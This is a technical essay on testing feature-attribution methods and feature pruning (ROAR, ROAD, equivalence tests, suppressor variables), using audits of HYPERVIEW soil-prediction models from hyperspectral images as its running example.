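Hooker and colleagues present this as a failure of fixed-model removal, but the formula for their data allows another reading. All 16 features share a common source of noise. A linear model can give weight to a feature unrelated to the answer, because subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the others. In that case, fixed-model removal correctly detected that the trained model used the "useless" features, and retraining correctly showed that the task could be done without them.

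ROAR has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that the attributions describe. If several inputs are redundant, like a and b above, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. The method can also fail for algorithms that ignore most of their inputs, such as a decision tree with a single test. For these algorithms, a random ranking can appear better than the best possible one unless the analyst recomputes the attributions after each round of training. Each tree in a random forest also ignores many features, so an auditor of the HYPERVIEW model would have to consider this problem.

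### When the pattern of gaps contains the answer

ROAR removes different pixels from each picture, and the positions of the missing pixels can reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a model that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. A new network can still get every picture right by looking at which side the grey patch is on. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the good method a bad score.

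Rong and colleagues checked whether this happens with real attributions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels to remove. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete photographs.

Such a leak keeps accuracy high, which lowers a method's score when the test removes the top pixels and raises it when the test keeps them. One smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last among four related methods in the removal test and first in the keeping test. Across all eight methods in the study, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. The same kind of leak may have contributed to the reversal in the ImageNet table, although Hooker and colleagues did not test for it.

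To make the gaps harder to spot, Rong and colleagues filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and a little noise. The correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.61. The altered pictures were also more like the images the original network was trained on. Tests with and without retraining now ranked the methods similarly, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Their method, called ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. ROAD relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, so it does not transfer directly to a table of unrelated measurements.

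Training can reward the leak. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021), the selection comes from attention, a part of the network that learns how much weight to give each word. Bai and colleagues point out that attention could highlight the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The rest of the network could then predict the label from the position of the highlighted word, without using the words' meaning.

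They demonstrated the effect with film reviews. They added four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, to every review and allowed attention only on these and the first five words. On the training reviews, one network put 68% of its attention on A when the review was positive. When the review was negative, it put 0.1% on A and 93% on the other three tokens. Because the four tokens were the same in every review, they could carry information only through how the network divided its attention among them.

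Post-hoc explanations can leak an answer too, as Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) explain in *Don't be fooled*. In classification, SHAP and integrated gradients score the inputs for one class at a time. Inputs that count against the class get low scores, so they disappear when the analyst keeps only the top few. Jethani and colleagues imagine a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain". Based on the full note, the patient might have a 55% chance of returning to hospital. An explanation for the class "will return" could leave out "denies", and the remaining words might then suggest an 80% chance.

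If the analyst computes each explanation for the true class, the choice of inputs depends on that class. Jethani and colleagues prove that a few selected inputs can then predict the true class better than all the inputs together. This cannot happen on average if the explanation does not depend on the true class. Explaining the model's predicted class instead removes that dependence, but the selected inputs can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is.

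An auditor can avoid leaks of this kind by removing the same features from every example. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this when they pruned the HYPERVIEW models. Every field kept the same features, so the pattern of missing features carried no information about any particular field.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Another objection to ROAR is that its results depend on the shape of the gaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated 2026) compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about a model. One removed random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same area. With half of the picture gone, new networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were random and 28% when they formed a rectangle. A network can largely reconstruct a bird from scattered pixels, but not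 from a picture with a large hole.

An attribution method that marks compact areas therefore has an advantage in ROAR, whether or not those areas matter to the model. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring the attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A second smoothing method gave similar results.

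This weakens the case for VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, the two winners in the ImageNet table. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the picture. That difference in shape may explain part of the two methods' lead. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect with its own attribution method, which matched two methods with smoother maps once its own maps were smoothed too.

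Song and colleagues still support using ROAR, but they recommend publishing each method's score with a measure of how blurry its maps are. A control with the same shape would also help. If a method marks solid patches, the auditor can compare them with solid patches in random places.

### Training a model to cope with missing inputs

Several newer tests try to prepare the model for missing inputs without training a new network for every ranking. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) introduced one called F-Fidelity. The analyst first fine-tunes a copy of the model (trains it a little further) on inputs with random parts missing. The analyst then removes the parts that the explanation marks as important, but never more of the input than was missing during fine-tuning. Because the gaps in the fine-tuning inputs are random, they cannot leak the answer into the training. The same copy can be used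 to test every explanation.

Zheng and colleagues tested their method, F-Fidelity, by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations, so they knew the correct order from best to worst. For one type of explanation on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories, ROAR's removal test ranked the versions in almost exactly the reverse order. Its correlation was 0.99, where −1 would have been perfect, while F-Fidelity's was −0.60. With another type of explanation, ROAR scored −0.66 and F-Fidelity scored −1.00. F-Fidelity's advantage depends on the data, though. On a set of sensor recordings of human activity, even plain deletion recovered the correct order.

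*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) prepares language models for removal tests during their normal fine-tuning. Masked language models usually train with 12% or 15% of the words hidden, but a removal test may hide up to 100%. After fine-tuning with amounts across this whole range, the model can be tested without further training.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) fine-tunes only the classification head, the final part that turns the network's internal values into an answer, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This is about 100 times faster than keep and retrain when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes through that data.

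*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the inputs in ways the model met in training. By this standard, hiding inputs from an ordinary model is not a valid test of an attribution. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still call full retraining one of the more defensible tests, provided the analyst compares the result with random removal, but they note that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments.

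Fine-tuning can also change what the test measures. Suppose an auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model 0.8a on data in which a is sometimes missing. The copy could learn to use b in those cases, and hiding a would then barely reduce its performance. This would show that the task can be done without a, but the developer's model still depends on a completely. Fine-tuning only the head reduces this risk, because the head cannot use information that the earlier layers have discarded.

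Making a small, realistic change to the input is often a better way to find out what a finished model uses. When the auditors of the horse classifier edited out the copyright tag, the result was an ordinary photograph of a horse, so they did not need to retrain the model.

### High accuracy from pixels that mean nothing to people

A model can keep nearly all its accuracy when given only a small part of the input, even if that part makes no sense to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) used backward selection to find a "sufficient input subset" of each picture, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the model confident in its answer when everything else is blank.

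1. Hide each remaining pixel in turn, and find the one whose absence reduces the model's confidence least.
2. Leave that pixel hidden, and repeat until none remain.
3. Keep the pixels that lasted longest, as many as it takes to bring the confidence above a threshold such as 99%.

This takes roughly half a million runs of the model for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 1,024 pixels. ImageNet pictures are much larger, so for those Carter and colleagues used the gradient to rank the pixels and hid many at a time.

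They then kept only the last 5% of pixels (about 51) in every CIFAR-10 image and trained new networks on these. The table gives the accuracy of three network designs.

| Training and test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on complete pictures | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Trained on complete pictures, tested on the selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Trained and tested on the selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
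| Trained and tested on a random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The result on ImageNet was similar. A network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for one trained on full images.

Four volunteers classified 100 of the CIFAR-10 pictures from only the selected 5% of pixels. They got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the complete pictures. On ImageNet, the selected pixels often lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

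Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a model treats pixels with no visible connection to a class as strong evidence for it. Because these pixel patterns also work on the test pictures, Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are in the benchmarks themselves, and that a network can score well by learning them.

The second row of the table is weak evidence for this, since the selection was designed to preserve that network's own answers. The third row is stronger evidence, but the positions of the selected pixels may leak the original network's prediction. Carter and colleagues chose the pixels separately for each picture, according to the original network's confidence in its predicted class, so a new network could learn to infer the prediction from which pixels remained. This would explain why the new networks came within 0.7 points of the old ones'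 accuracy on the selected pixels, both on normal pictures and on a set with artificial blur and noise. Training a network on the positions alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much of the accuracy comes from them.

The new networks were either using patterns that may exist only in the benchmark or copying the answers of an older network. Either way, high accuracy on a few inputs doesn't show that a model is reasoning soundly. The same caution applies to a pruned model. If three features predict soil phosphorus nearly as well as 1,200, they may measure phosphorus, but they could just as well identify the farm.

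### Controls for a pruning test

A pruning test alone gives two error values, one before pruning and one after. Four controls make it possible to interpret the difference.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random subsets of the same size | Whether almost any few features would have done as well |
| A subset chosen by another ranking | Whether the attribution method found better features than a simpler score would |
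| The complement, meaning all the features except the chosen ones | Whether the task needs the chosen features or can replace them |
| Repeated training with different random seeds | Whether the difference in error is larger than the variation from one run to the next |

Hooker and colleagues used versions of all four. They compared each method with random rankings, with the edge filter and with the other attribution methods, tested both removing and keeping the top pixels, and trained five networks each time. In the keeping test, networks given the top tenth of pixels as ranked by integrated gradients reached 70% accuracy, compared with 64% for a random tenth. Without the random ranking, the 70% would have suggested that integrated gradients had found the right pixels.

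Zaigrajew and colleagues reported none of these controls for the HYPERVIEW models, only a comparison of each pruned model with the full one.

The random control matters most there. A version with 1,200 overlapping features has about 287 million possible sets of three, and the full models did no better than the constant predictor on mean absolute error, so even a poorly chosen set might have performed nearly as well. A few dozen random sets would be enough to show how SHAP's choice compares, and the small forest needed for each would train quickly.

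For the second control, the auditors could have ranked the features by gain. If the top-ranked features had done equally well, the auditors would not have needed SHAP to find a smaller model.

The complement would be a forest trained on the other 1,197 features. It would probably do about as well as the original, since near-duplicates of the three chosen features would remain. The chosen features would then be enough to match the full model but not necessary, as with the two instruments. If one of the satellite's bands became faulty, an engineer could therefore replace a feature that depended on it.

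A test with several random seeds would have to repeat the choice of features as well as the final training. A forest grown from a different seed may rank near-duplicate features differently, which might have led the auditors to choose another three. Repeating only the final training would measure how stable the results are for one set of features, but not how much luck went into choosing that set.

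## How much accuracy is lost, and how should the loss be measured?

Researchers usually report the cost of pruning as a percentage rise in error, such as the "up to 5%" in the audit of the HYPERVIEW winner. A 5% rise can be trivial or serious, depending on how far the model was ahead of the constant predictor to begin with. Skill measures that lead. It is the share of the constant predictor's error that a model removes:

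skill = 1 − (model's error / constant predictor's error)

A perfect model has a skill of 1, the constant predictor has a skill of 0, and anything worse than the constant predictor has a negative skill. If pruning raises a model's error by a fraction r, then

share of skill lost = r × (1 − skill) / skill

When the error rises by 5%, a model with a skill of 0.9 loses 0.6% of that skill, a model with a skill of 0.5 loses 5%, and a model with a skill of 0.1 loses 45%. The weak model loses a larger share because its remaining error is large compared with the error it has removed.

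### The winner on three bands

Wijata, Ruszczak and colleagues (2026), in *RGB is (Almost) All You Need*, reran the EagleEyes method on a few of the contest's 150 bands. The smallest version used one red, one green and one blue band, roughly what an ordinary camera records. The table compares this version's mean absolute error (MAE) with the official test results that Nalepa and colleagues give for the winning entry and the constant predictor.

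| Soil property | Constant predictor | EagleEyes, 150 bands | EagleEyes, 3 bands | Rise in error | Skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 21.649 | 19.064 | 20.197 | 5.9% | 44% |
| Potassium | 45.017 | 37.829 | 39.571 | 4.6% | 24% |
| Magnesium | 30.500 | 25.949 | 28.048 | 8.1% | 46% |
| pH | 0.201 | 0.174 | 0.181 | 4.0% | 26% |

The errors rose by 4% to 8%, but the model lost between a quarter and nearly a half of its skill.

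The contest score leads to a similar conclusion. It compares the model's squared errors with the constant predictor's, so skill on this measure is 1 minus the score. The score rose from 0.795 to 0.878, so skill fell from 0.205 to 0.122, a loss of 40%. For magnesium alone, the loss was 74%. The winner has so little skill that making each of its errors just 5% larger would have about the same effect as the overall change. Its squared errors would grow by about 10%, raising its score to 0.876 and reducing its skill by 40%.

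Adding a near-infrared band to the three colours improved the score to 0.867, which kept 65% of the winner's skill. The version with ten bands scored 0.852 and kept 72%.

Both papers almost certainly used the same test fields, which a fair comparison requires. Wijata and colleagues also list root mean squared errors. Squaring these, dividing by the constant predictor's official errors and averaging gives 0.878, 0.868 and 0.852, within 0.001 of the published scores. However, the reduced versions used only a random forest, while the winning entry also had a nearest-neighbours part, so the missing bands may not account for the whole loss.

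A score of 0.878 is still respectable for the contest, since it matches the fourth-placed entry, a neural network that used all 150 bands.

### Did the audited models have any skill?

In the 2024 audit, even the full models had slightly higher errors than the official constant predictor. The table shows the version with 1,200 features.

| Soil property | Constant predictor | Full model | Three features |
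|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 21.6 | 22.6 | 23.3 |
| Potassium | 45.0 | 48.4 | 48.7 |
| Magnesium | 30.5 | 31.3 | 32.6 |
| pH | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.213 |

If all three columns refer to the same fields, the full model's skill was negative for every soil property, from −0.02 for pH to −0.08 for potassium. A program that uses no features would then have beaten both the full and the pruned model, so the small rise in error after pruning would not be evidence that three features are enough for the task.

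The fields may not be the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the contest's split into training and test fields and report errors on "the test dataset". Several of them work for the contest's organisers, who hold the unpublished answers, so they may have used the contest's test fields. But they may instead have held back some of the training fields, and they report no error for a constant predictor. On a random fifth of the training fields, the constant predictor's phosphorus error would typically vary by about 5% from one split to another, which could explain the gap for phosphorus. The gap for potassium is larger and harder to explain by chance.

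The choice of measure also matters, because a model that avoids a few very large errors but makes many small ones slightly larger could have some skill in squared error and none in mean absolute error (MAE).

The audited models may therefore have been useful, but the 5% figure is no evidence that the pruned models kept any useful accuracy. Adding the constant predictor's errors on the same fields to the audit's table would have shown whether they did.

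### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

Zaigrajew and colleagues use a two-sample t-test to support the claim that the pruned and full models perform similarly. This test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that the data may fail to contradict it either because any difference is too small to matter or because the data are too few or too variable to reveal one that does.

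The official phosphorus results show that a two-sample t-test can miss a large loss of accuracy. The winner's published errors imply that its absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 21. With 1,154 fields, two models' mean absolute errors would have to differ by about 1.7 to be significantly different at the 5% level. The winner's advantage over the constant predictor is only 2.6, so a pruned model that had lost half of that advantage would be judged "not significantly different" from the winner at least two times in three.

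The audit doesn't specify which numbers its test compared, so nobody can work out how large a loss it could have missed. A paired test would be more sensitive than an unpaired one, because it compares the two models field by field, which removes the variation caused by some fields being hard for both.

Wijata and colleagues use p-values even less informatively. Their tables highlight models whose predictions do not differ significantly from the true values. One simple tree-based model with three bands scored 1.03, worse than the constant predictor, yet its pH predictions have a p-value of 0.75. The most accurate potassium predictions in the four-band table have a p-value that rounds to zero. A test of averages would give results like these, because it detects only whether predictions are too high or too low overall. The constant predictor would pass such a test. For phosphorus, it always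 predicts 70.3, the average of the training fields, and the test fields average 70.8.

### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the auditor instead assumes that the difference is large enough to matter and checks whether the data contradict that. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests.

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
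2. Test the hypothesis that the pruned model is worse by at least the margin.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is better by at least the margin.
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if the data reject both.

At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

The meaning of the result depends on the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives "within 2% of baseline accuracy" as an example, though it prefers margins tied to a practical requirement. For a weak model, even a small percentage margin allows a large loss of skill. A margin of 2% on the winner's phosphorus error would allow a pruned model to lose 15% of its skill, and a margin of 5% would allow it to lose 37%.

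Setting the margin in units of skill is safer. Suppose an auditor will accept losing a tenth of the winner's phosphorus skill. The winner's advantage is 2.6, so the margin is 0.26. Two hypothetical pruned models, A and B, each have an average error 0.10 higher than the winner's on the 1,154 test fields, but the change varies more from field to field for model B than for model A.

| | Model A | Model B |
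|---|---|---|
| Average rise in error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of the change across fields | 3 | 6 |
| p-value of an ordinary paired test | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.39 |
| Equivalent within 0.26? | Yes | Not shown |

The ordinary test shows no significant difference for either model. The p-value is higher for model B, even though the evidence of equivalence is weaker there.

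The full model's advantage over the constant predictor is itself an estimate, so a margin calculated from the test results isn't fixed in advance. The auditor can instead fix the fraction of that advantage that pruning may lose, here a tenth. For each field, the auditor takes the rise in error caused by pruning and subtracts a tenth of the full model's advantage on that field. If the average of these differences is convincingly below zero, the pruned model has kept at least nine tenths of the advantage.

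A non-inferiority test checks only whether the pruned model is worse than the original by more than an acceptable margin, because few auditors would object if it were better. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test when a candidate model has advantages that accuracy doesn't capture, such as lower cost or easier interpretation.

A test across fields compares one pruned model with one full model, but a claim about the pruning method also has to account for differences between training runs. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) re-examined a comparison of two ways to train an image model, each run twice. The average AUCs were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show that the methods were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai calculated that two runs per method gave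 the test only about a 3% chance of passing, and that an 80% chance would take 12 runs per method even if the methods were truly identical. Testing on more images would not remove the variation between runs. Random forests train quickly, so an auditor of the HYPERVIEW models could do a dozen runs.

More runs would not make the result apply to other farms. Prediction errors may also be similar for fields on the same farm. If so, the usual confidence interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if every field were independent.

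### Choosing the features without the test set

All these calculations assume that the test fields were not used to choose the features. Suppose an auditor tries 30 equally good sets of features, and chance moves each set's test error by about 0.18, the standard error for model B. The set with the lowest test error will appear about 0.36 better than it really is, which is 14% of the winner's phosphorus advantage.

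An auditor can also accidentally tune the number of features to the test set. Cross-validation avoids both problems by using only the training data.

1. Put the test data aside and divide the training data into, say, ten parts.
2. Leave out one part, rank the features on the other nine, and train models on the top one, two, three, five, ten and so on.
3. Measure the errors on the part left out, and repeat until each part has had its turn.
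4. Choose the smallest number of features whose average error stays within the margin.
5. Rank the features again on all the training data, train the final model, and use the test data once.

The auditor has to rank the features again in each round of cross-validation, without using the part of the data held out for testing. If the auditor ranks them only once, on all the training data, every part will have influenced the choice of features before it is used as a test.

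Zaigrajew and colleagues don't say which fields they used for their importance charts or how they chose the feature counts of 3, 5 and 6, so the test fields may have influenced those choices somewhat.

The contest was open to a mild form of this problem, because teams could see their scores on half of the test fields, and that half also counted towards the final score. EagleEyes submitted 67 times and the runner-up 78 times. All top five teams did slightly worse on the full test set than on the visible half, by 0.007 to 0.011. They may have tuned their models to the visible fields, but the hidden half could also have been a little harder. Teams with about half as many submissions had similar gaps, which favours the second explanation.

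### Does SHAP choose better features?

Recent comparisons don't establish that SHAP is the best way to rank features for pruning. *Strategic inputs* (2025) compared a Shapley-based ranking called ShapG with permutation importance on ten datasets, keeping the top 80% of features. Both rankings preserved performance well on the five classification datasets. On the five regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity, performance stayed stable with permutation importance but fell with ShapG.

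HYPERVIEW is also a regression task, and a plausible reason for the difference is that permutation importance takes accuracy into account, while the usual Shapley ranking does not. But ShapG is only one approximation to Shapley values, and removing a fifth of the features is a much less demanding test than removing 99.8% of them.

*LLpowershap* (2024) reports that its own SHAP-based method scored highest on most of its classification datasets. It also found that a fixed cut-off, which kept the top 3% of features, did well in cross-validation on one cancer dataset but worse than the other methods on the test set. An auditor who decides in advance to keep 1% of the features, or three features, risks the same result.

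Medical researchers often have too many inputs as well. *Machine learning model for detecting masked hypertension in young adults* had 335 variables for 1,042 people and tried five approaches, including a SHAP-based method, a choice based on the medical literature and no selection at all. The last two are useful comparisons because a subject expert may do as well as an algorithm, and selection may not help. *A methodological showcase*, a study of deaths from COVID-19, compared the top six features by random-forest importance with the top six by Shapley value.

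The HYPERVIEW runner-up, the team MOAH, used recursive feature elimination. This method trains a model, drops the least important features and retrains on the rest, repeating until the chosen number remain. MOAH used a random forest of 100 trees, ranked the features by gain and stopped when 500 were left. The team then added combinations of the ten best features and, for phosphorus and potassium, information about the curvature of the spectrum.

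Recursive elimination handles duplicates better than a single ranking does. Suppose that features a and b are identical and split the credit, with an importance of 3 each, while an unrelated feature c has an importance of 4. An auditor who ranks the features once and keeps the best will choose c. Recursive elimination removes one feature at a time, so it drops a or b first. After retraining, the remaining copy has the full importance of 6, so c is dropped next and the more useful feature is kept. With hundreds of overlapping features, as in HYPERVIEW, an auditor who relies on a single SHAP ranking could easily discard the more useful feature.

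### A different model on the same four bands

The accuracy lost by removing inputs also depends on the model. Wijata and colleagues tested TerraMind, a large neural network already trained on satellite images and other maps of the Earth. After further training on the contest's fields, its best version scored 0.796 with only four bands (red, green, blue and near-infrared), almost the same as the winner's score with all 150.

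| Model | Bands | Score | Share of the winner's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| EagleEyes | 150 | 0.795 | 100% |
| EagleEyes, forest only | 10 | 0.852 | 72% |
| EagleEyes, forest only | 4 | 0.867 | 65% |
| EagleEyes, forest only | 3 | 0.878 | 60% |
| TerraMind, best version | 10 | 0.817 | 89% |
| TerraMind, best version | 4 | 0.796 | 99.5% |
| TerraMind, best version | 3 | 0.825 | 85% |

A pruning test measures how well one kind of model can do with the remaining inputs, and a better model may recover the lost accuracy. The forest's poor result on four bands therefore does not prove that the images lacked the information.

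Training details can matter more than the choice of bands. TerraMind did worse by 0.021 on the ten-band images than on the four-band images, although the ten bands include the same four. The extra bands cannot have removed information, so the difference must come from how the model learned. Without standardisation, a routine step that puts all the numbers on a common scale, every four-band version scored above 2.7, far worse than the constant predictor.

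The score of 0.796 is probably slightly optimistic, because it is the best of the 32 four-band versions listed, and the next best scored 0.805. Some of the weaker entries also contain mistakes. For example, two versions with different sizes and different numbers of bands are listed with identical prediction errors for all four soil properties. The best version's score does match the one calculated from its listed prediction errors, to within rounding.

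TerraMind also receives the whole picture of a field, including shapes and textures that most of the winner's features leave out. The winner averaged the pixels before computing half of its features. The shapes and textures may help TerraMind estimate soil properties, but they may also help it recognise the farm.

In *Spectral Gaps and Spatial Priors*, Leonardi, Brovelli and colleagues (2026) independently obtained a similar result. They gave TerraMind 12 inputs, each from the contest band closest to a Sentinel-2 satellite band. It scored 0.813, against 0.810 for SpectralEarth, a model designed for hyperspectral images that used every band. The same reduction in bands reduced performance much more in other tasks. The 12-band model scored about 11 points lower out of 100 on maps of tree species and about 8 points lower on crop maps. A few bands can therefore be enough for these soil data but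 not for hyperspectral images in general.

Using the full spectrum may still improve accuracy. In *A Hybrid Framework for Soil Property Estimation from Hyperspectral Imaging*, Ayuba, Guillemaut and colleagues (2025) report a leaderboard score of 0.762 for a model that used all 150 bands. They compare it with the 0.781 that the winner, EagleEyes, scored on the visible half of the test fields. The 0.762 may come from the same half, so it isn't safe to compare it directly with TerraMind's 0.796.

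### Why a few inputs are often enough

One reason is that neighbouring bands are largely redundant. A second copy of a measurement helps a model average out camera errors but adds no new information about the soil.

The soil properties also have no sharp signature that a narrow band could detect. According to Ayuba and colleagues, phosphorus, potassium and magnesium lack distinctive features between 400 and 2,500 nanometres. Leonardi and colleagues suggest that models estimate them indirectly from organic matter and clay, which affect broad parts of the spectrum. Organic matter is a plausible clue because it darkens soil in visible light. Clay is less plausible here because the signal they describe is near 2,200 nanometres and the contest images stop at 942.

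Noise in the true values also makes the percentage increase in error from pruning look small, even when the pruned model has learned much less. No model can predict the part of a field's laboratory value that is unrelated to the image, and this part adds about the same amount to every model's squared error. Suppose two models have squared errors of 50 and 100 before noise. If noise adds 800 to both, the errors become 850 and 900, and the gap shrinks from 100% to about 6%.

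Noise also makes complicated models harder to train. In a linear regression with independent features, each extra coefficient raises the squared error on new data by roughly the noise variance divided by the number of training examples. For phosphorus, taking the winner's squared error of 805 as the noise variance and dividing by 1,732 fields gives about 0.5 per coefficient. A feature that explains less variance than this makes the predictions worse. All 1,200 features would add at least 560, four times the winner's gain of 143. A random forest controls this problem better than plain regression, but it still gains little from hundreds of weak features.

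Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argue that noisy data tend to make many models about equally accurate, often including simple ones. This is a good reason to look for a simple model before accepting a complicated one, but the simple model may still be too inaccurate to use, since all the models may be poor.

### Savings and rare cases

Removing features mainly saves computing, while removing bands can also make the camera cheaper. Wijata and colleagues hope that farmers will one day test soil with a phone camera. Going from 150 bands to four also cuts the data by a factor of 37.5.

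But the best four-band model was the largest version of TerraMind, which has 307 million parameters. The smallest version, with 5.8 million, scored 0.831 on the same bands and kept 82% of the winner's skill. A satellite operator would have to choose between a four-band camera that needs a larger model and a camera with more bands that can use a smaller one.

Fewer inputs don't always make a model easier to inspect. An expert could plot nearly everything a decision forest does with three features. TerraMind takes in only four bands, but it combines thousands of pixels in ways no chart can fully show.

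*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sensibly suggests counting a method as more efficient only if its results are non-inferior, meaning worse by no more than a set margin, and it uses measurably less of some resource, such as computing time. It also recommends a smaller margin for users to whom a wrong action would be especially harmful.

The average error doesn't show how the loss is spread across fields. If the winner's phosphorus error rises by 5%, or about 0.95 per field on average, every estimate could be slightly worse, or 19 fields in 20 could be unaffected while the error on the remaining one grows by 19, as much as the winner's average error. The second case would matter more to the farmers concerned. The contest models were already least accurate on nutrient-rich fields, where a farmer might safely use less fertiliser.

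An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison on the unusual fields alone, but five per cent of the test set is only 58 fields, too few for a precise answer. In a sample that small, chance alone would move a model's average phosphorus error by about 3 units, more than the winner's whole advantage over the constant predictor. Comparing the models field by field would reduce this uncertainty, but probably not enough to confirm a small difference. The operator would need data from more unusual fields to find out whether three features are enough for them.

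## When do attributions mislead an auditor?

An auditor can calculate attributions correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The attributions may give a harmless input a high score, which is a false alarm, or fail to reveal a shortcut the model depends on, which is a miss. Misses are harder to catch, because an auditor can run a later test on an input with a high score but won't know to test for a shortcut they haven't noticed.

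### Inputs that help without predicting the answer

Suppose a sensor measures a soil property z, but daylight d distorts the reading, so that x1 = z + d. A light meter beside it records only the daylight, so x2 = d. z and d are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best model is x1 − x2, which recovers z exactly.

The meter's reading contains no information about the soil, but the best model needs it to subtract the daylight from the other reading. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable. SHAP assigns it high importance. If z and d follow bell curves, x2's global importance is 71% of x1's with interventional SHAP and 45% with conditional SHAP. Removal tests also make x2 look important.

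| Model or test | MSE |
|---|---|
| The best model, x1 − x2 | 0 |
| The same model with x2 replaced by its mean | 1 |
| The same model with x2 shuffled | 2 |
| A new model trained on x1 alone | 0.5 |
| A new model trained on x2 alone | 1 |

Only the last row reveals that x2 is unrelated to the soil, because an MSE of 1 is no better than the constant predictor's.

The model's formula uses x2, so changing x2 would change the output. In the data, however, x2 carries no information about the answer, because knowing x2 by itself would not help anyone guess z. Even the model's output is uncorrelated with x2, because brighter daylight raises both readings equally and the subtraction cancels it.

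Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. Age would then get a high score, and a doctor who knew it was unrelated to the disease might reject a sound model. For the same reason, a high score for a person's sex or race does not show that a model treats it as evidence for the answer. The model may be removing the influence of sex or race from other inputs.

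Nearly all the usual methods credit suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a two-feature problem and finds that gradients, permutation importance and hiding inputs from the trained model all credit them. Haufe and colleagues add both forms of SHAP, integrated gradients and LRP to the list. In the experiments of an earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many popular methods did poorly when suppressors were present.

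One method that Wilming and colleagues studied does give x2 a score of zero. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 in the soil example. An auditor can similarly check whether each highly ranked feature predicts the answer by itself. A feature that doesn't cannot be a shortcut on its own, and deleting it may only make the model worse.

The check can miss features that predict the answer only in combination. Suppose the answer is whether two fair coins match. Neither coin predicts this alone, but together they determine it. Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the answer, so neither coin would get credit. That seems too strict for an audit, because two harmless-looking inputs could form a shortcut in the same way.

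The high score for x2 is also useful to an auditor who wants to know which instruments must keep working, because it shows that the model depends on the light meter. If a light meter at another site reads twice as high, the model outputs z − d and its MSE rises from 0 to 1.

The HYPERVIEW winner plausibly relies on suppressors. It predicted soil properties with some skill, although one team found almost no correlation between single bands and those properties. Its influential gradient features are differences in reflectance between neighbouring bands, so any brightness the bands share cancels out. If the audit's chart included a band with no known link to potassium, a soil expert could not conclude from this that the model was wrong to use it.

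### Watermarks that stand out in any model

A suppressor at least affects the model's accuracy. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heatmaps also highlight things simply because they are conspicuous.

The experiment used three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale, translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a usable shortcut. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it didn't help distinguish cats from dogs. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, one for each combination of five random data splits and five sets of starting weights. The table gives the average AUC.

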